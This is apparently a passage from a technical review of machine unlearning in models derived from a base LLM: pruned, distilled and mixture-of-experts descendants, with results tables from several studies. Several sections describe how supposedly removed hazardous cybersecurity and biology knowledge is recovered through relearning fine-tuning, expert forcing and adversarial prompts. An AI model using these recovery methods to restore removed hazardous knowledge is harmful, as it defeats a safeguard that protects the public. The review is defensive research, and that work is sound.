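The slope with respect to log p_φ(x) is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. If training lowers the probability of every token in a 200-token passage by about 11%, the ratio r for the whole passage falls to about 10⁻¹⁰, and with β = 0.1 the slope falls to 0.18. The same β thus reduces the slope sooner on long passages than on short answers.

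The frozen copy should be made from the descendant, because the base may assign quite different probabilities to the same text. If a pruned model already assigns the books a much lower probability than the base does, using the base as the reference would make r small from the start. Training would then barely change the pruned model, even if it could still complete some passages.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the hidden states at a chosen layer instead of the output probabilities:

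L_RMU(φ) = E_F[Σ_t ‖h_φ(t) − c·u‖²] + α·E_R[Σ_t ‖h_φ(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

The vector h_φ(t) is the hidden state for token t, and h₀(t) is its value in the same model before unlearning. For forget texts, training pulls every hidden state toward the same target vector, which has a random direction u and a length set by c. Later layers then receive much the same input whatever the text says, so they have little basis for predicting the next word. For retain texts, the other term, weighted by α, keeps the hidden states close to h₀(t).

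Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compared the three objectives on Llama-3.1-8B. They paired gradient ascent and NPO with ordinary training on retain texts, which turns gradient ascent into gradient difference. The forget set came from WMDP-Cyber, which contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on these questions. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and measured accuracy on the other 20%. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

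| Model | MMLU (%) | Cyber accuracy after unlearning (%) | Cyber accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 before unlearning | – |
| Gradient difference | 61.3 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 60.6 | 23.9 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |

All three models appeared to have forgotten the material, and all three recovered nearly all of it. RMU resisted relearning slightly better but removed far more general knowledge. Yin and colleagues found a different order using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned unlearned 1-billion-parameter Llama models on 20 forget examples, then measured how much the models' answers to other forget questions overlapped with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.35 for NPO, 0.43 for gradient difference and 0.47 for RMU. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume that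 the objective that worked best on the base model will also work best on its descendants.

Other objectives train an existing student to match an unlearned teacher, but they need the teacher as well as the two sets of text. In mixture-of-experts models, the router can interfere with all three objectives.

### What to set again on each model

Finding a learning rate takes a few short runs. The descendant keeps the material if the rate is too low, and loses its fluency before the developer can find a good stopping point if the rate is too high. The retain weight (λ or α) also needs tuning with short runs, because the size of the forget gradient relative to the retain gradient can differ between models.

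The number of training steps used on the base model is a poor stopping rule for its descendants. Xiao, Xu and colleagues instead tracked the loss on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, relative to its value before unlearning, and stopped when it reached a threshold. They chose the threshold separately for each method so that forget accuracy was close to chance while MMLU stayed reasonable. In the cyber experiment, training ended at a relative loss of 1.50 for gradient difference, 1.58 for NPO and 1.21 for RMU. The rule adjusts for each descendant's starting loss, but a threshold chosen for one method can't be assumed to suit another.

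There is no equivalent of the 25% guessing rate for a publisher's books. One substitute is to give the descendant the openings of comparable books it cannot have seen, such as ones published after its training, and measure how much its continuations overlap with the real text. Pushing the forget set's overlap far below that level would be excessive and could reveal which books the developer removed.

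RMU needs the most adjustment. The vector u must have as many entries as the descendant's hidden state, so a student with a 2,048-entry hidden state cannot use the base's 4,096-entry vector. The strength c has to suit the usual length of the hidden states. A target of length 20 would double the length of states that measure 10 but halve that of states that measure 40. The layer number may also no longer identify the same layer. Layer 8 of a 32-layer base has no exact counterpart in a 16-layer student, and inserting two layers near the bottom of the base would turn layer 8 into layer 10. For an expanded model, the developer can use the original layer at its new position. For a student, the layer at the same relative depth is only a starting guess, so the developer should also try its neighbours.

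Finally, the retain set must cover the tasks this descendant is used for. If the phone model has learned to summarize messages and the base model's retain set does not cover that skill, nothing in the objective would protect it directly. Yin and colleagues' experiments show how limited a retain set's protection can be. They added a term that kept their models' predictions stable on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Across five methods, average utility was 0.149 with this term and 0.091 without it. Utility combines nine measurements on material outside the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even with the term, three of the 14 methods tested on the 1-billion-parameter model reduced its MMLU score to near chance. Retaining general instructions evidently did not protect factual knowledge, and it is unlikely to protect a specialized skill.

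### How well settings carry over

The most direct evidence on reusing settings comes from the same study. Yin and colleagues developed Margin Calibration, an extra training stage for models that have already undergone unlearning. For each token of an answer, they calculate a margin m, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the strongest alternative. The stage adds the loss

(1/κ)·log(1 + exp(κ·(m − m_ref)))

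where m_ref is the margin in an oracle model and κ sets how sharply the loss bends. The slope stays close to 1 while m is well above m_ref, even if the token is already unlikely, and fades only when m falls below m_ref. The Alpaca term and the original unlearning objective run alongside it.

Yin and colleagues chose the settings for the extra stage using five unlearning methods on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They then applied these settings unchanged, including the length of 80 training steps, to other models. One was Phi-3.5-mini, from a different family. They first taught it the TOFU answers and ran all 14 unlearning methods on it afresh, so this tests only whether the settings of the extra stage work on another model.

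Forgetting improved for all 14 methods. After fine-tuning on 20 forget examples, the average overlap with the other answers fell from 0.432 to 0.210. Utility fell for 13 of the 14 methods, from 0.099 to 0.047 with NPO and to zero with gradient difference, RMU and two others.

Two details make the collapse harder to interpret. The Phi models' average utility was only 0.098 before the extra stage, so it could not fall much further. The utility score is also a harmonic mean of nine components and drops to zero if any one of them does, so a model that scores zero may still have some abilities. The change of model family does not always explain the damage, because RMU's utility after the extra stage was also zero on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For gradient difference, however, utility after that stage was 0.109 on Llama and zero on Phi.

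Besides Phi-3.5-mini, which is not a descendant of Llama, the study covers Llama 3.1 8B and its two pruned and distilled descendants, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Yin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of all three Llama models, so their results show the effect of using the same settings on a model and its descendants. The next table gives MMLU accuracy after ordinary unlearning and after the extra stage. JensUn is an unlearning method that steers a model's answers toward a fixed target.

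| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.469 → 0.381 | 0.612 → 0.608 | 0.659 → 0.653 |
| NPO | 0.477 → 0.442 | 0.618 → 0.616 | 0.667 → 0.654 |
| RMU | 0.468 → 0.268 | 0.597 → 0.601 | 0.658 → 0.643 |
| JensUn | 0.479 → 0.445 | 0.614 → 0.428 | 0.669 → 0.235 |

The RMU settings were harmless on the base but reduced its smallest descendant's score almost to 0.25, the level of guessing. JensUn did the most damage to the base. Most methods did better on the larger models, and eleven of the 14 lowered the score by no more than 0.02 at 3B and 0.03 at 8B. Descendants are usually smaller than their base, so settings that are safe on the base may be too aggressive for them. These experiments are weaker evidence about removing inherited material, because each model learned about the invented authors through its own fine-tuning.

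A sensitivity test on the 1-billion-parameter model would have given little warning. Changing one setting at a time moved the average relearning score by at most 0.040, but that score measures forgetting, not the loss of other abilities.

Yin and colleagues also found that no single adjustment repairs the damage. Raising the weight of the Alpaca term from 0.05 to 0.2 doubled utility for gradient difference, from 0.109 to 0.221, and made relearning harder. But it made SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a frozen reference, much easier to reverse, increasing its relearning score from 0.025 to 0.187. Stopping earlier did not help gradient difference, whose utility was zero in all five runs with a shorter schedule or a target margin.

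Margin Calibration is also hard to apply to descendants because it needs an oracle model, which few of them have. Yin and colleagues tested a version that replaces the oracle with the model from before unlearning and adds a term to protect performance on the retain set. On the 1-billion-parameter model, this version's average relearning score was 0.202, compared with 0.179 for the oracle version and 0.414 without the extra stage. Average utility dropped from 0.11 to 0.07.

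Xiao, Xu and colleagues had better results when they repeated their own method, Minor Component Unlearning, on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The method is based on the observation that hidden states vary mostly along a few dominant directions. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, and relearning quickly reverses those changes. Minor Component Unlearning removes the K most dominant directions from the hidden states before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to change the model along other directions.

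For the cross-model trial, they started from their strongest existing combination, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions and filters dominant directions out of the gradients. They ran it with and without the new step on two WMDP subjects, cybersecurity and biology, and on a set of dated historical events. They measured the relearning gap, which is how many percentage points accuracy rose after relearning.

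The new step reduced the gap in all six model-subject pairs. On cybersecurity, it fell from 4.0 to 1.9 points for Gemma and from 13.7 to 7.4 for Qwen. The smallest improvements were from 5.5 to 5.1 for Gemma on biology and from 1.1 to 0.8 for Qwen on historical events. MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. However, the existing combination left Qwen with 39.4% accuracy on historical events before any relearning, well above guessing, so the gap there was small partly because there was less to relearn.

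The stopping rule is one likely reason for the milder side effects. Xiao, Xu and colleagues used the same training and evaluation procedure as on Llama, stopping according to each model's WikiText loss, whereas Margin Calibration ran for a fixed number of steps. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the stopping rule is the cause. The results also do not show that a method will work on a much smaller model, since Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size as the Llama model it was developed on. For a descendant, the safest inference is that the objective and stopping rule are worth reusing, while the numerical settings are only initial guesses.

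### Pruned models

On a pruned model, the developer can run any of the three objectives on the surviving weights by applying the pruning mask M to the gradient:

φ ← φ − η·(M ⊙ ∇L(φ))

Pruning initially seemed to help unlearning. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) credits Jia and colleagues with showing in 2023 that training which pushes many weights toward zero can make unlearning more effective, but notes that this work did not produce a smaller model. Later research examined whether the choice of which weights to prune itself carries the influence of the deleted data.

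Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 image classifier after training on all the data and again after training without 5% of it. They removed 60% of the weights both times, but only about 58% of the pruned positions overlapped. They conclude that the mask, which records which weights were removed, depends on the training data and that a person's right to deletion should extend to it. Ordinary unlearning on the surviving weights cannot change the mask.

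The last point is sound, but the 58% figure is weak evidence that the deletion changed the mask. If overlap means the share of one mask's pruned positions that the other also prunes, two masks that each prune 60% of positions at random would overlap by 60% on average, so 58% is about what unrelated masks would give. Removing 5% of the data seems unlikely to have changed the mask so completely, and differences between the training runs, such as the order of the examples, could have had the same effect. A fair control would be to prune two models trained on identical data with different random seeds.

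Their remedy, which they call un-pruning, lets the mask change during unlearning:

1. Fill the pruned positions with their values from before training, or with random numbers. Most unlearning methods would leave them at zero otherwise.
2. Run an unlearning method on the resulting full-size model.
3. Restore the pruned positions whose weights are now largest, up to a fixed share, and set the others back to zero.
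4. Repeat these steps several times, then prune the smallest weights until the model is as sparse as it was originally.

For example, if a model is 60% sparse and each of four rounds restores 5% of the weights, sparsity falls to 40% before the final pruning returns it to 60%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues tested un-pruning only on image classifiers, after deleting a random 10% of the training images. They compared the results with a model retrained and pruned again without those images. At 60% sparsity, the divergence between the weights of the original pruned model and those of the retrained model was 19.68. Un-pruning reduced it to 16.85 with an unlearning method based on Fisher information, but only to 19.66 with gradient ascent. Four of the six unlearning methods barely reduced the divergence at any of the three sparsity levels.

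The study also gives a theoretical limit on the error, which depends partly on the overall size of the surviving weights. All else equal, this limit would shrink as pruning removed more weights. In the experiments, however, the divergence grew with sparsity for four of the six methods, so the measurements do little to confirm the formula.

A separate test measured how closely images reconstructed from the models matched the real training images. The similarity fell from 0.444 for the original pruned model to 0.379 after un-pruning with 20% of the data deleted. Un-pruning changes the weights as well as the mask, so this drop does not show how much information was in the mask.

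Un-pruning a large language model also requires enough memory to restore the full-size model temporarily. Filling the pruned positions with their original starting values worked better than using random numbers, but someone who received only the pruned model is unlikely to have those values. It may be more useful to check how the developer chose the mask. Many pruning methods for language models use a small sample of text, called a calibration set, to help identify unimportant weights. If that sample contained the publisher's books, pruning the unlearned base again with clean text would remove the books' direct influence on the mask. If the mask depended only on the size of weights trained on trillions of tokens, a few books probably had little effect on it.

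Tai and colleagues use the forget set to decide what to prune in the first place. Their method, PruneForget, applies to structured pruning, and they tested it only on image classifiers and image generators. It calculates a sensitivity score for each group of weights:

S = √(G_F / (G_R + ε))

G_F is the squared size of the gradient on the forget images, using a loss that makes the classifier's predictions uniform. G_R is the squared size of the ordinary training gradient on the retain images, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A group with a high score matters more for the forget images than for the retain images.

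The method then adjusts all three stages of pruning. Before pruning, it shrinks sensitive groups more strongly while training on gradient difference. During pruning, it divides each group's usual importance by a standardized version of its score and removes the groups with the lowest results. For example, a group with importance 6 and standardized score 3 gets 2, so the method removes it before a group with importance 4 and standardized score 1, which gets 4. Ordinary pruning would remove the second group first. After pruning, the method trains the remaining weights on gradient difference again.

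Tai and colleagues report that PruneForget's results were very close to those of an oracle model that they retrained and then pruned, and that PruneForget was faster. But a small distance from the oracle is not very informative on the CIFAR-10 image set. When they removed a random 10% of the images, ordinary pruning without a separate unlearning method already produced a model within 0.43 percentage points of the oracle, averaged over the deleted, retained and test images. Pruning first and then running SFRon, an existing unlearning method, increased the distance to 6.70 points. An unlearning method can apparently do more harm than good on a pruned model when there is little left to forget.

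PruneForget makes a new pruned model from a full-size one, so it suits a developer who still has the base model and the resources to prune it again. Someone with only the finished pruned model can use just the last stage, gradient difference on the surviving weights. For language models, Tai and colleagues point to LLM-Eraser, an earlier method that also uses the forget set to choose which weights to prune. LLM-Eraser did not perform well when they applied it directly to vision models, so there is little reason to assume that PruneForget's results would carry over to language models.

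### Every holder needs the forget set

Anyone who reruns unlearning on a descendant needs the forget set. A publisher that wants its books out of a model would have to let the developer send the books to every company that holds a descendant. If the forget set contains personal records, sharing it would spread the data that someone asked to have deleted. If it contains dangerous knowledge, each copy is a security risk. The developer can avoid sharing the forget set by collecting the descendants and rerunning unlearning itself, but only if their holders are willing to hand them over.

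*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial way around the problem. The method needs neither the original training data nor gradients, only synthetic examples that resemble the data. It measures how well each component of a layer can reproduce the layer's output on its own, after rescaling. To remove a class, it deletes the components that do this best for synthetic examples of that class. On CIFAR-10, this removed image classes without further training. Kashyap and colleagues also tested the method on language models, but only for pruning.

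Synthetic examples can represent a class of images, such as cats, because any typical picture of a cat is enough. They might also work for a broad subject such as cybersecurity. But they are a poor substitute for a particular book, since a synthetic passage close enough to replace the original would be a copy of it.

The work also grows with the number of descendants. A small search over three learning rates and two retain weights takes six runs per model, or 30 for five descendants, and each run needs testing at several stopping points. The process must be repeated for each new deletion request, which may need different settings because the best ones depend on the material as well as the model. In Xiao, Xu and colleagues' experiments on Llama, removing the two most dominant directions left a relearning gap of 6.2 points for cybersecurity and 16.4 for biology. Removing four reduced the biology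 gap to 2.9 but increased the cybersecurity gap to 8.0.

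## Unlearning in upcycled mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token through only a few of its N experts, E₁ to E_N. For a token with hidden state x, the router multiplies x by a matrix Θ that has one row for each expert. This gives a score for each expert:

s = Θx

The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores, and a softmax function turns scores into positive weights called gates. The output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs:

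y = Σ_{i ∈ S(x)} g_i(x) · E_i(x)

Here S(x) is the set of selected experts and g_i(x) is the gate for expert i. In the original upcycling recipe, from *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), the router starts with random weights, so the base model's unlearning update δ has no entries for them.

### Copying the base's update into every expert

One shortcut is to add each feed-forward block's part of δ to every expert made from that block. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this, so the argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result.

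Suppose first that each expert is a single matrix W_i. After adding δ to all of them, the layer computes

Σ g_i(W_i + δ)x = Σ g_iW_ix + (Σ g_i)·δx

If the gates sum to 1, the layer receives the full change δx, whichever experts the router selects. If they sum to 0.4, the layer receives only 40% of δx.

The sum of the gates depends on whether the layer applies the softmax before or after selecting the top k experts. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders. If the layer selects first and applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, the gates always sum to 1. If it applies the softmax to all the scores first, the selected gates usually sum to less than 1. With eight experts and a newly initialized router, each gate is then about 1/8, so the gates of two selected experts sum to about 0.25. He and colleagues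 got better models by applying the softmax first, so developers have a reason to use the order that delivers only part of the update.

Multiplying δ by 2.5 would correct for gates that sum to 0.4, but the sum varies from token to token, and a token whose gates sum to 0.8 would receive twice the intended change. Some developers also enlarge the experts' weights during upcycling to make up for small gates. If they multiplied W by c, the matching update is cδ. He and colleagues' larger model has two matrices in each block and squares the positive values between them, so multiplying both by c multiplies the output by c³. With two of eight experts active and gates that sum to 0.25, c is the cube root of 4, about 1.59, because 0.25 × 4 = 1.

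Real experts are nonlinear, but this doesn't matter while they are still exact copies of the base's block. Each copy plus δ is then identical to the unlearned base's block, so gates that sum to 1 reproduce that block's output. Nonlinearity becomes a problem once further training has changed the experts. For example, suppose a unit turns negative values into zero and receives an input of 1 on a passage from the publisher's books. Its incoming weight is 1 in the base, and the update of −2 lowers this to −1, so the unit outputs 0. If later training has raised the weight to 3 in one expert, the same update lowers it only to 1, and the unit still responds to the passage.

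How far experts drift from the original block depends on their training. Huang, Ye and colleagues (*DeRS*, 2025) write each trained expert as W_i = W_base + Δ_i. In a vision-language model with four experts per layer, they found a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the experts and the original block (1 means the weights point in the same direction). He and colleagues also measured a similarity close to 1 after upcycling a 2-billion-parameter model at a low, constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate again at the start of upcycling, similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 and the model predicted text better. If the weights keep the same overall size, a similarity of 0.65 means they differ from the original by about 84% of that size. Even at 0.999 the difference is about 4%, and an unlearning update may be no larger than that.

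When a block is sliced into smaller experts, as in Qwen1.5-MoE and the method that *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes, the developer must also cut δ in the same places. Suppose a block has two halves, the layer holds two copies of each half, and the router selects two experts. He et al. initialize the router so that it selects one copy of each half. If later training leads it to select both copies of the same half for some token, that token receives one half of δ twice and the other half not at all.

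Finally, the updates to the attention layers change the hidden states that reach each router, so the router may select different experts even if its own weights are unchanged. The shortcut is most plausible for a lightly trained model made of whole copies with gates that sum to 1. It takes little enough effort to be worth trying there, as long as the developer tests the result as strictly as any other.

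### How the router hides what the experts know

The alternative is to rerun one of the usual objectives on the upcycled model. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, tried this on two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The next table shows their gradient ascent results on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 0.25.

| Weights trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: cyber accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: cyber accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
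|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.419 | 0.598 | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Experts and routers | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.246 | 0.315 |
| Routers only | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.238 | 0.332 |
| Experts only | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.260 | 0.344 |

Both models lost much of their general knowledge, whichever weights Zhuang and colleagues trained. When they trained only the routers, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The experts' weights had not changed, so whatever they had stored was still there.

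A short calculation shows why training changes the routing. Raising expert i's score by a small amount ε changes the layer's output by about

ε · g_i · (E_i(x) − y)

If expert A makes the publisher's next word more likely than the layer's output as a whole does, gradient ascent lowers A's score, because that makes the word less likely. Once another expert scores higher than A, the token no longer passes through A, and A receives no further gradient from it. The forget loss has improved, but A's weights haven't changed.

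In a DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer, between six and nine of the 64 experts processed most of the tokens in the forget texts. As gradient ascent continued, the model selected fewer and fewer of its original experts for these texts, while the forget loss kept improving. Zhuang and colleagues call this an expert-selection shift. In their account, the replacement experts never held the unwanted knowledge, so training them to forget it damages their useful knowledge.

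Freezing the routers does not prevent the shift, because each router's input depends on earlier layers that are still changing. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, confirmed this with RMU on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured routing stability, the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning divided by the number selected at either time. If five of eight selected experts stay the same, stability is 5/11, or about 0.45. On retain texts, stability was 0.43 after ordinary unlearning and 0.57 with frozen routers. MMLU accuracy was no better with frozen routers (0.32) than after ordinary unlearning (0.35).

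### Unlearning a single expert

SEUF, the method that Zhuang and colleagues propose, trains one expert and its router and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It works with any of the usual objectives:

1. Run a sample of the forget set through the model and record the gates. Zhuang and colleagues found that about 100,000 tokens were enough. The experts chosen from such a sample overlapped by 94% with those chosen from the full set.
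2. Calculate an affinity score for each expert, which is its average gate over all tokens, counting a gate of 0 when the router does not select it. An expert with a gate of 0.3 on half the tokens scores 0.15.
3. Choose the expert with the highest score in the whole model.
4. Train that expert and its router on the unlearning objective plus an anchor loss, α·‖g − a‖². The vector g contains the layer's gates, and a has a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all the others. Lowering this loss keeps the chosen expert active, so the router cannot avoid it.

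The trained weights make up 0.06% of Qwen1.5-MoE, or roughly 9 million of its 14.3 billion parameters. The table gives the model's scores on the WMDP cybersecurity test.

| Objective | Ordinary: cyber accuracy | Ordinary: MMLU | With SEUF: cyber accuracy | With SEUF: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.299 | 0.501 |
| Gradient difference | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.530 |
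| NPO | 0.345 | 0.461 | 0.320 | 0.547 |
| RMU | 0.261 | 0.356 | 0.254 | 0.535 |

With gradient ascent, SEUF recovered more than half of the lost general knowledge at almost the same level of forgetting. The anchor loss seems to contribute little to this recovery. When Zhuang and colleagues removed it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, forgetting was unchanged and MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.549 to 0.544. Most of the benefit probably comes from training so few weights. Freezing all earlier layers also keeps the inputs to the chosen expert's router the same.

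To check whether the choice of expert matters, Zhuang and colleagues ran RMU on a random expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, cyber accuracy stayed at 0.351, compared with 0.254 when they used the expert with the highest affinity. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell slightly lower with the random expert (0.272) than with the chosen one (0.286). In a second test, which measures how much a model's answers about real people overlap with the correct answers, the chosen expert did better on both models. The DeepSeek result shows that accuracy can fall close to guessing when training disturbs an expert with no special connection to the subject, so a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone from the experts that held it.

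Unlearning more experts lowered MMLU accuracy further in these experiments. At similar levels of forgetting, accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 0.510 with one expert unlearned, 0.465 with the top six in one layer, and 0.257 with the top six across different layers. Unlearning four shared experts, which process every token, along with the top expert reduced accuracy to 0.355. Zhuang and colleagues argue that changes in different layers disrupt the model more than changes in one layer. That explanation does not hold for both models, because on Qwen1.5-MoE accuracy was lower with the top six experts in one layer (0.257) than with the top six across layers (0.387).

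### Spreading the work over several experts

*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), argues that targeting a single expert for unlearning is not enough. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models they examined, forget texts strongly activated several experts, and the router seldom sent retain-set texts to some of those experts. Their method, TRACE, tries to correct both problems.

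Its starting point is the gradient that each expert receives. An expert learns only from the tokens that pass through it. Let p_f be the share of forget tokens that use a given expert and p_r the share of retain tokens that do. With gradient difference, the expert's gradient is

∇L = −p_f·ḡ_f + λ·p_r·ḡ_r

where ḡ_f and ḡ_r are the average loss gradients over the forget and retain tokens that reach it, and λ is the retain weight. Suppose an expert processes 40% of the forget tokens but only 2% of the retain tokens. If λ is 1 and the average gradients are equally large, the push to forget is 20 times as strong as the protection. Raising λ to 20 would balance the two for this expert. But another expert, with 10% of the forget tokens and 30% of the retain tokens, would then receive 60 times as much pressure to retain as to forget, and would hardly unlearn anything.

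TRACE therefore treats the experts separately. It selects every expert whose p_f is at least

τ = Q₃ + 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of p_f over all experts. With quartiles of 0.05 and 0.13, the threshold is 0.25. Only the selected experts train. TRACE then gives extra weight to the retain tokens that pass through them, aiming to bring the weighted share of retain tokens at each expert up to its p_f. If two out of 100 retain tokens reach the expert in the example, they would each need a weight of 20 to raise its share from 2% to 40%. The method finds the weights α by minimizing

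‖Mᵀα/N − p_f‖² + γ·‖α − 1‖²

with every weight at least 1. M records which of the N retain tokens use which selected experts, p_f is now the list of forget shares for those experts, and γ penalizes weights that differ from 1.

Xie and colleagues removed cybersecurity and biology knowledge together from two models. They also tested ESFT, an existing fine-tuning method that trains the highest-scoring experts in every layer.

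| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: forget accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: forget accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.539 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.567 |
| Gradient difference | 0.256 | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.372 |
| SEUF | 0.261 | 0.492 | 0.283 | 0.455 |
| ESFT | 0.283 | 0.532 | 0.249 | 0.510 |
| TRACE | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.264 | 0.554 |

TRACE preserved almost all general knowledge in both models, and most of its advantage over gradient difference came from selecting experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, training only the selected experts raised MMLU accuracy from 0.230 to 0.573, and the new token weights added less than 0.01.

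The test on the third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is closer to the publisher's case. Xie and colleagues made it unlearn the Harry Potter books, which they did not have to teach it first because it could already reproduce some of the text. On a scale from 0 to 100, TRACE reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text from 15.9 to 0, and its score on questions about the books from 45.8 to 10.7. SEUF reduced them to 0.3 and 11.4. On related material that the model was supposed to keep, it scored 66.0 after TRACE and 55.5 after SEUF, compared with 62.5 before unlearning.

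TRACE's score for retained knowledge exceeds the original model's because the model learned more from the retain texts during unlearning. TRACE trained on them for two epochs and SEUF for only one, which favours TRACE in this comparison. The overlap of exactly 0 is also suspicious, because even unrelated English passages normally share some common words. It suggests that the model gives empty or broken continuations when given an opening from the books. That would stop the copying, but an outsider could easily notice such output.

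The token weights raised the retained-knowledge score on this model from 55.2 to 66.0, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula. In the example with 100 tokens, minimizing the formula with γ = 0.1 gives the two relevant tokens a weight of only 1.04, far below 20, and a larger γ lowers it further. Tokens that pass through many selected experts would gain more weight, but dividing by a larger N would reduce that gain. Xie and colleagues report stable results for γ from 0.1 to 10. Either their code scales the two terms differently or the reweighting matters less than the rise in the score suggests.

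### One expert or several

The two studies seem to disagree about whether training several experts harms a model, and the retain set may explain much of the difference. Zhuang and colleagues compared different numbers of experts using gradient ascent without a retain term, so nothing protected the additional experts. TRACE protects its selected experts with retain texts. Zhuang and colleagues' results on a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, also weaken the case for training only one expert. With gradient ascent on WMDP, ESFT trained 14% of the weights and SEUF 0.41%, yet both ended with an MMLU accuracy of about 0.64 and a cyber accuracy of about 0.26.

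Upcycled models give a further reason to doubt that editing one expert is enough. Zhuang and colleagues' explanation depends on the unselected experts never having held the material. This is reasonable for a model trained as a mixture from the start, but experts that are whole copies of a dense block all start with everything the block had stored. Suppose a layer has four identical experts, and unlearning removes the publisher's books from expert A only. If the router selects A with a gate of 0.6 and B with a gate of 0.4, 40% of the layer's original contribution to a memorized passage remains. If it selects B and C, all of the contribution remains. The more similar the experts still are, the more of them the developer needs to edit.

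Only one model in these experiments is clearly upcycled: Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made from Qwen-1.8B. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained as a mixture of experts from the start. He et al. list Mixtral as upcycled but note that its developers published no details, and neither Xie et al. nor Zhu et al. say how Qwen3-30B-A3B began. Ordinary unlearning damaged both Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the expert-selection shift does not depend on upcycling. But Qwen1.5-MoE is a single example, made with sliced blocks and added randomness, so it provides little evidence about models upcycled from whole copies.

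Zhu and colleagues have come closest to examining what remains in the experts that a model no longer uses. Their expert-forcing test took forget questions that the model routed to different experts after unlearning and sent them through the experts it had selected before. This raised accuracy on WMDP from 0.26 to 0.37 for a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning, and from 0.25 to 0.33 for one unlearned with SEUF. Some of the knowledge had therefore survived in experts that the router had stopped selecting.

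Their own method, GRIP, restricts changes to the router and leaves all the experts free to change. For retain texts that already use expert j, training cannot change j's score. For other retain texts, the score can rise, but not enough for j to be selected. If the lowest selected expert scores 2.0 and j scores 1.4, the increase must stay below 0.6. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRIP combined with RMU gave an MMLU accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for SEUF, and expert forcing raised WMDP accuracy only from 0.24 to 0.27. Training took 1.71 times as long as without the restriction. A faster version, which corrects the routers once after unlearning, took 1.21 times as long and gave similar accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues did not report expert forcing results for it.

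Expert forcing uses only the experts that the model originally selected, so it would still miss any of the books' passages that remain in unedited copies of the experts that the router seldom chose for those books. A stricter check would send the publisher's passages through each of the other experts in turn and measure whether the model can continue them.

This work also lacks relearning tests. Zhuang and colleagues optimized 400 adversarial prompts against DeepSeek-V2-Lite after SEUF and recovered nothing, but they did not fine-tune the unlearned model on forget data. Xie and colleagues report no such test either, and Zhu and colleagues used only expert forcing and altered prompts as attacks. The closest result comes from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge into dedicated experts that a developer can remove before release. Of the usable methods,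 its released model had the lowest WMDP accuracy after standard fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning took place before the experts were removed, so the result does not show how quickly someone could restore the knowledge afterwards.

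## Rebuilding a descendant by distilling from an unlearned teacher

Instead of trying to take something out of the old descendant, a developer can replace it. In the publisher's case, the developer would take the base that no longer continues the books, use it as the teacher, and make the phone model again. There are six steps:

1. Unlearn the teacher. This is usually the base after unlearning, but any combination of models that gives corrected outputs will do.
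2. Check the teacher on the forget and retain sets, because the student will copy its remaining knowledge and its damage along with its abilities.
3. Choose the student's starting weights: random numbers, the old student's weights, or something in between.
4. Choose the distillation data, which is the text on which the student imitates the teacher.
5. Train the student until it comes close enough to the teacher on the retain set.
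6. Repeat whatever training the old student received after its own distillation, such as instruction tuning, and test the result.

The starting weights largely determine how much the rebuild costs and how easily someone could bring the books back.

### Two students with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, examined the effect of the starting weights in two small settings. In the language setting, they aimed to remove Korean and keep English. They trained the original model, which had 100 million parameters and a scaled-down Gemma 2 architecture from Google, on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. They trained the oracle, which had the same architecture, on only the English half.

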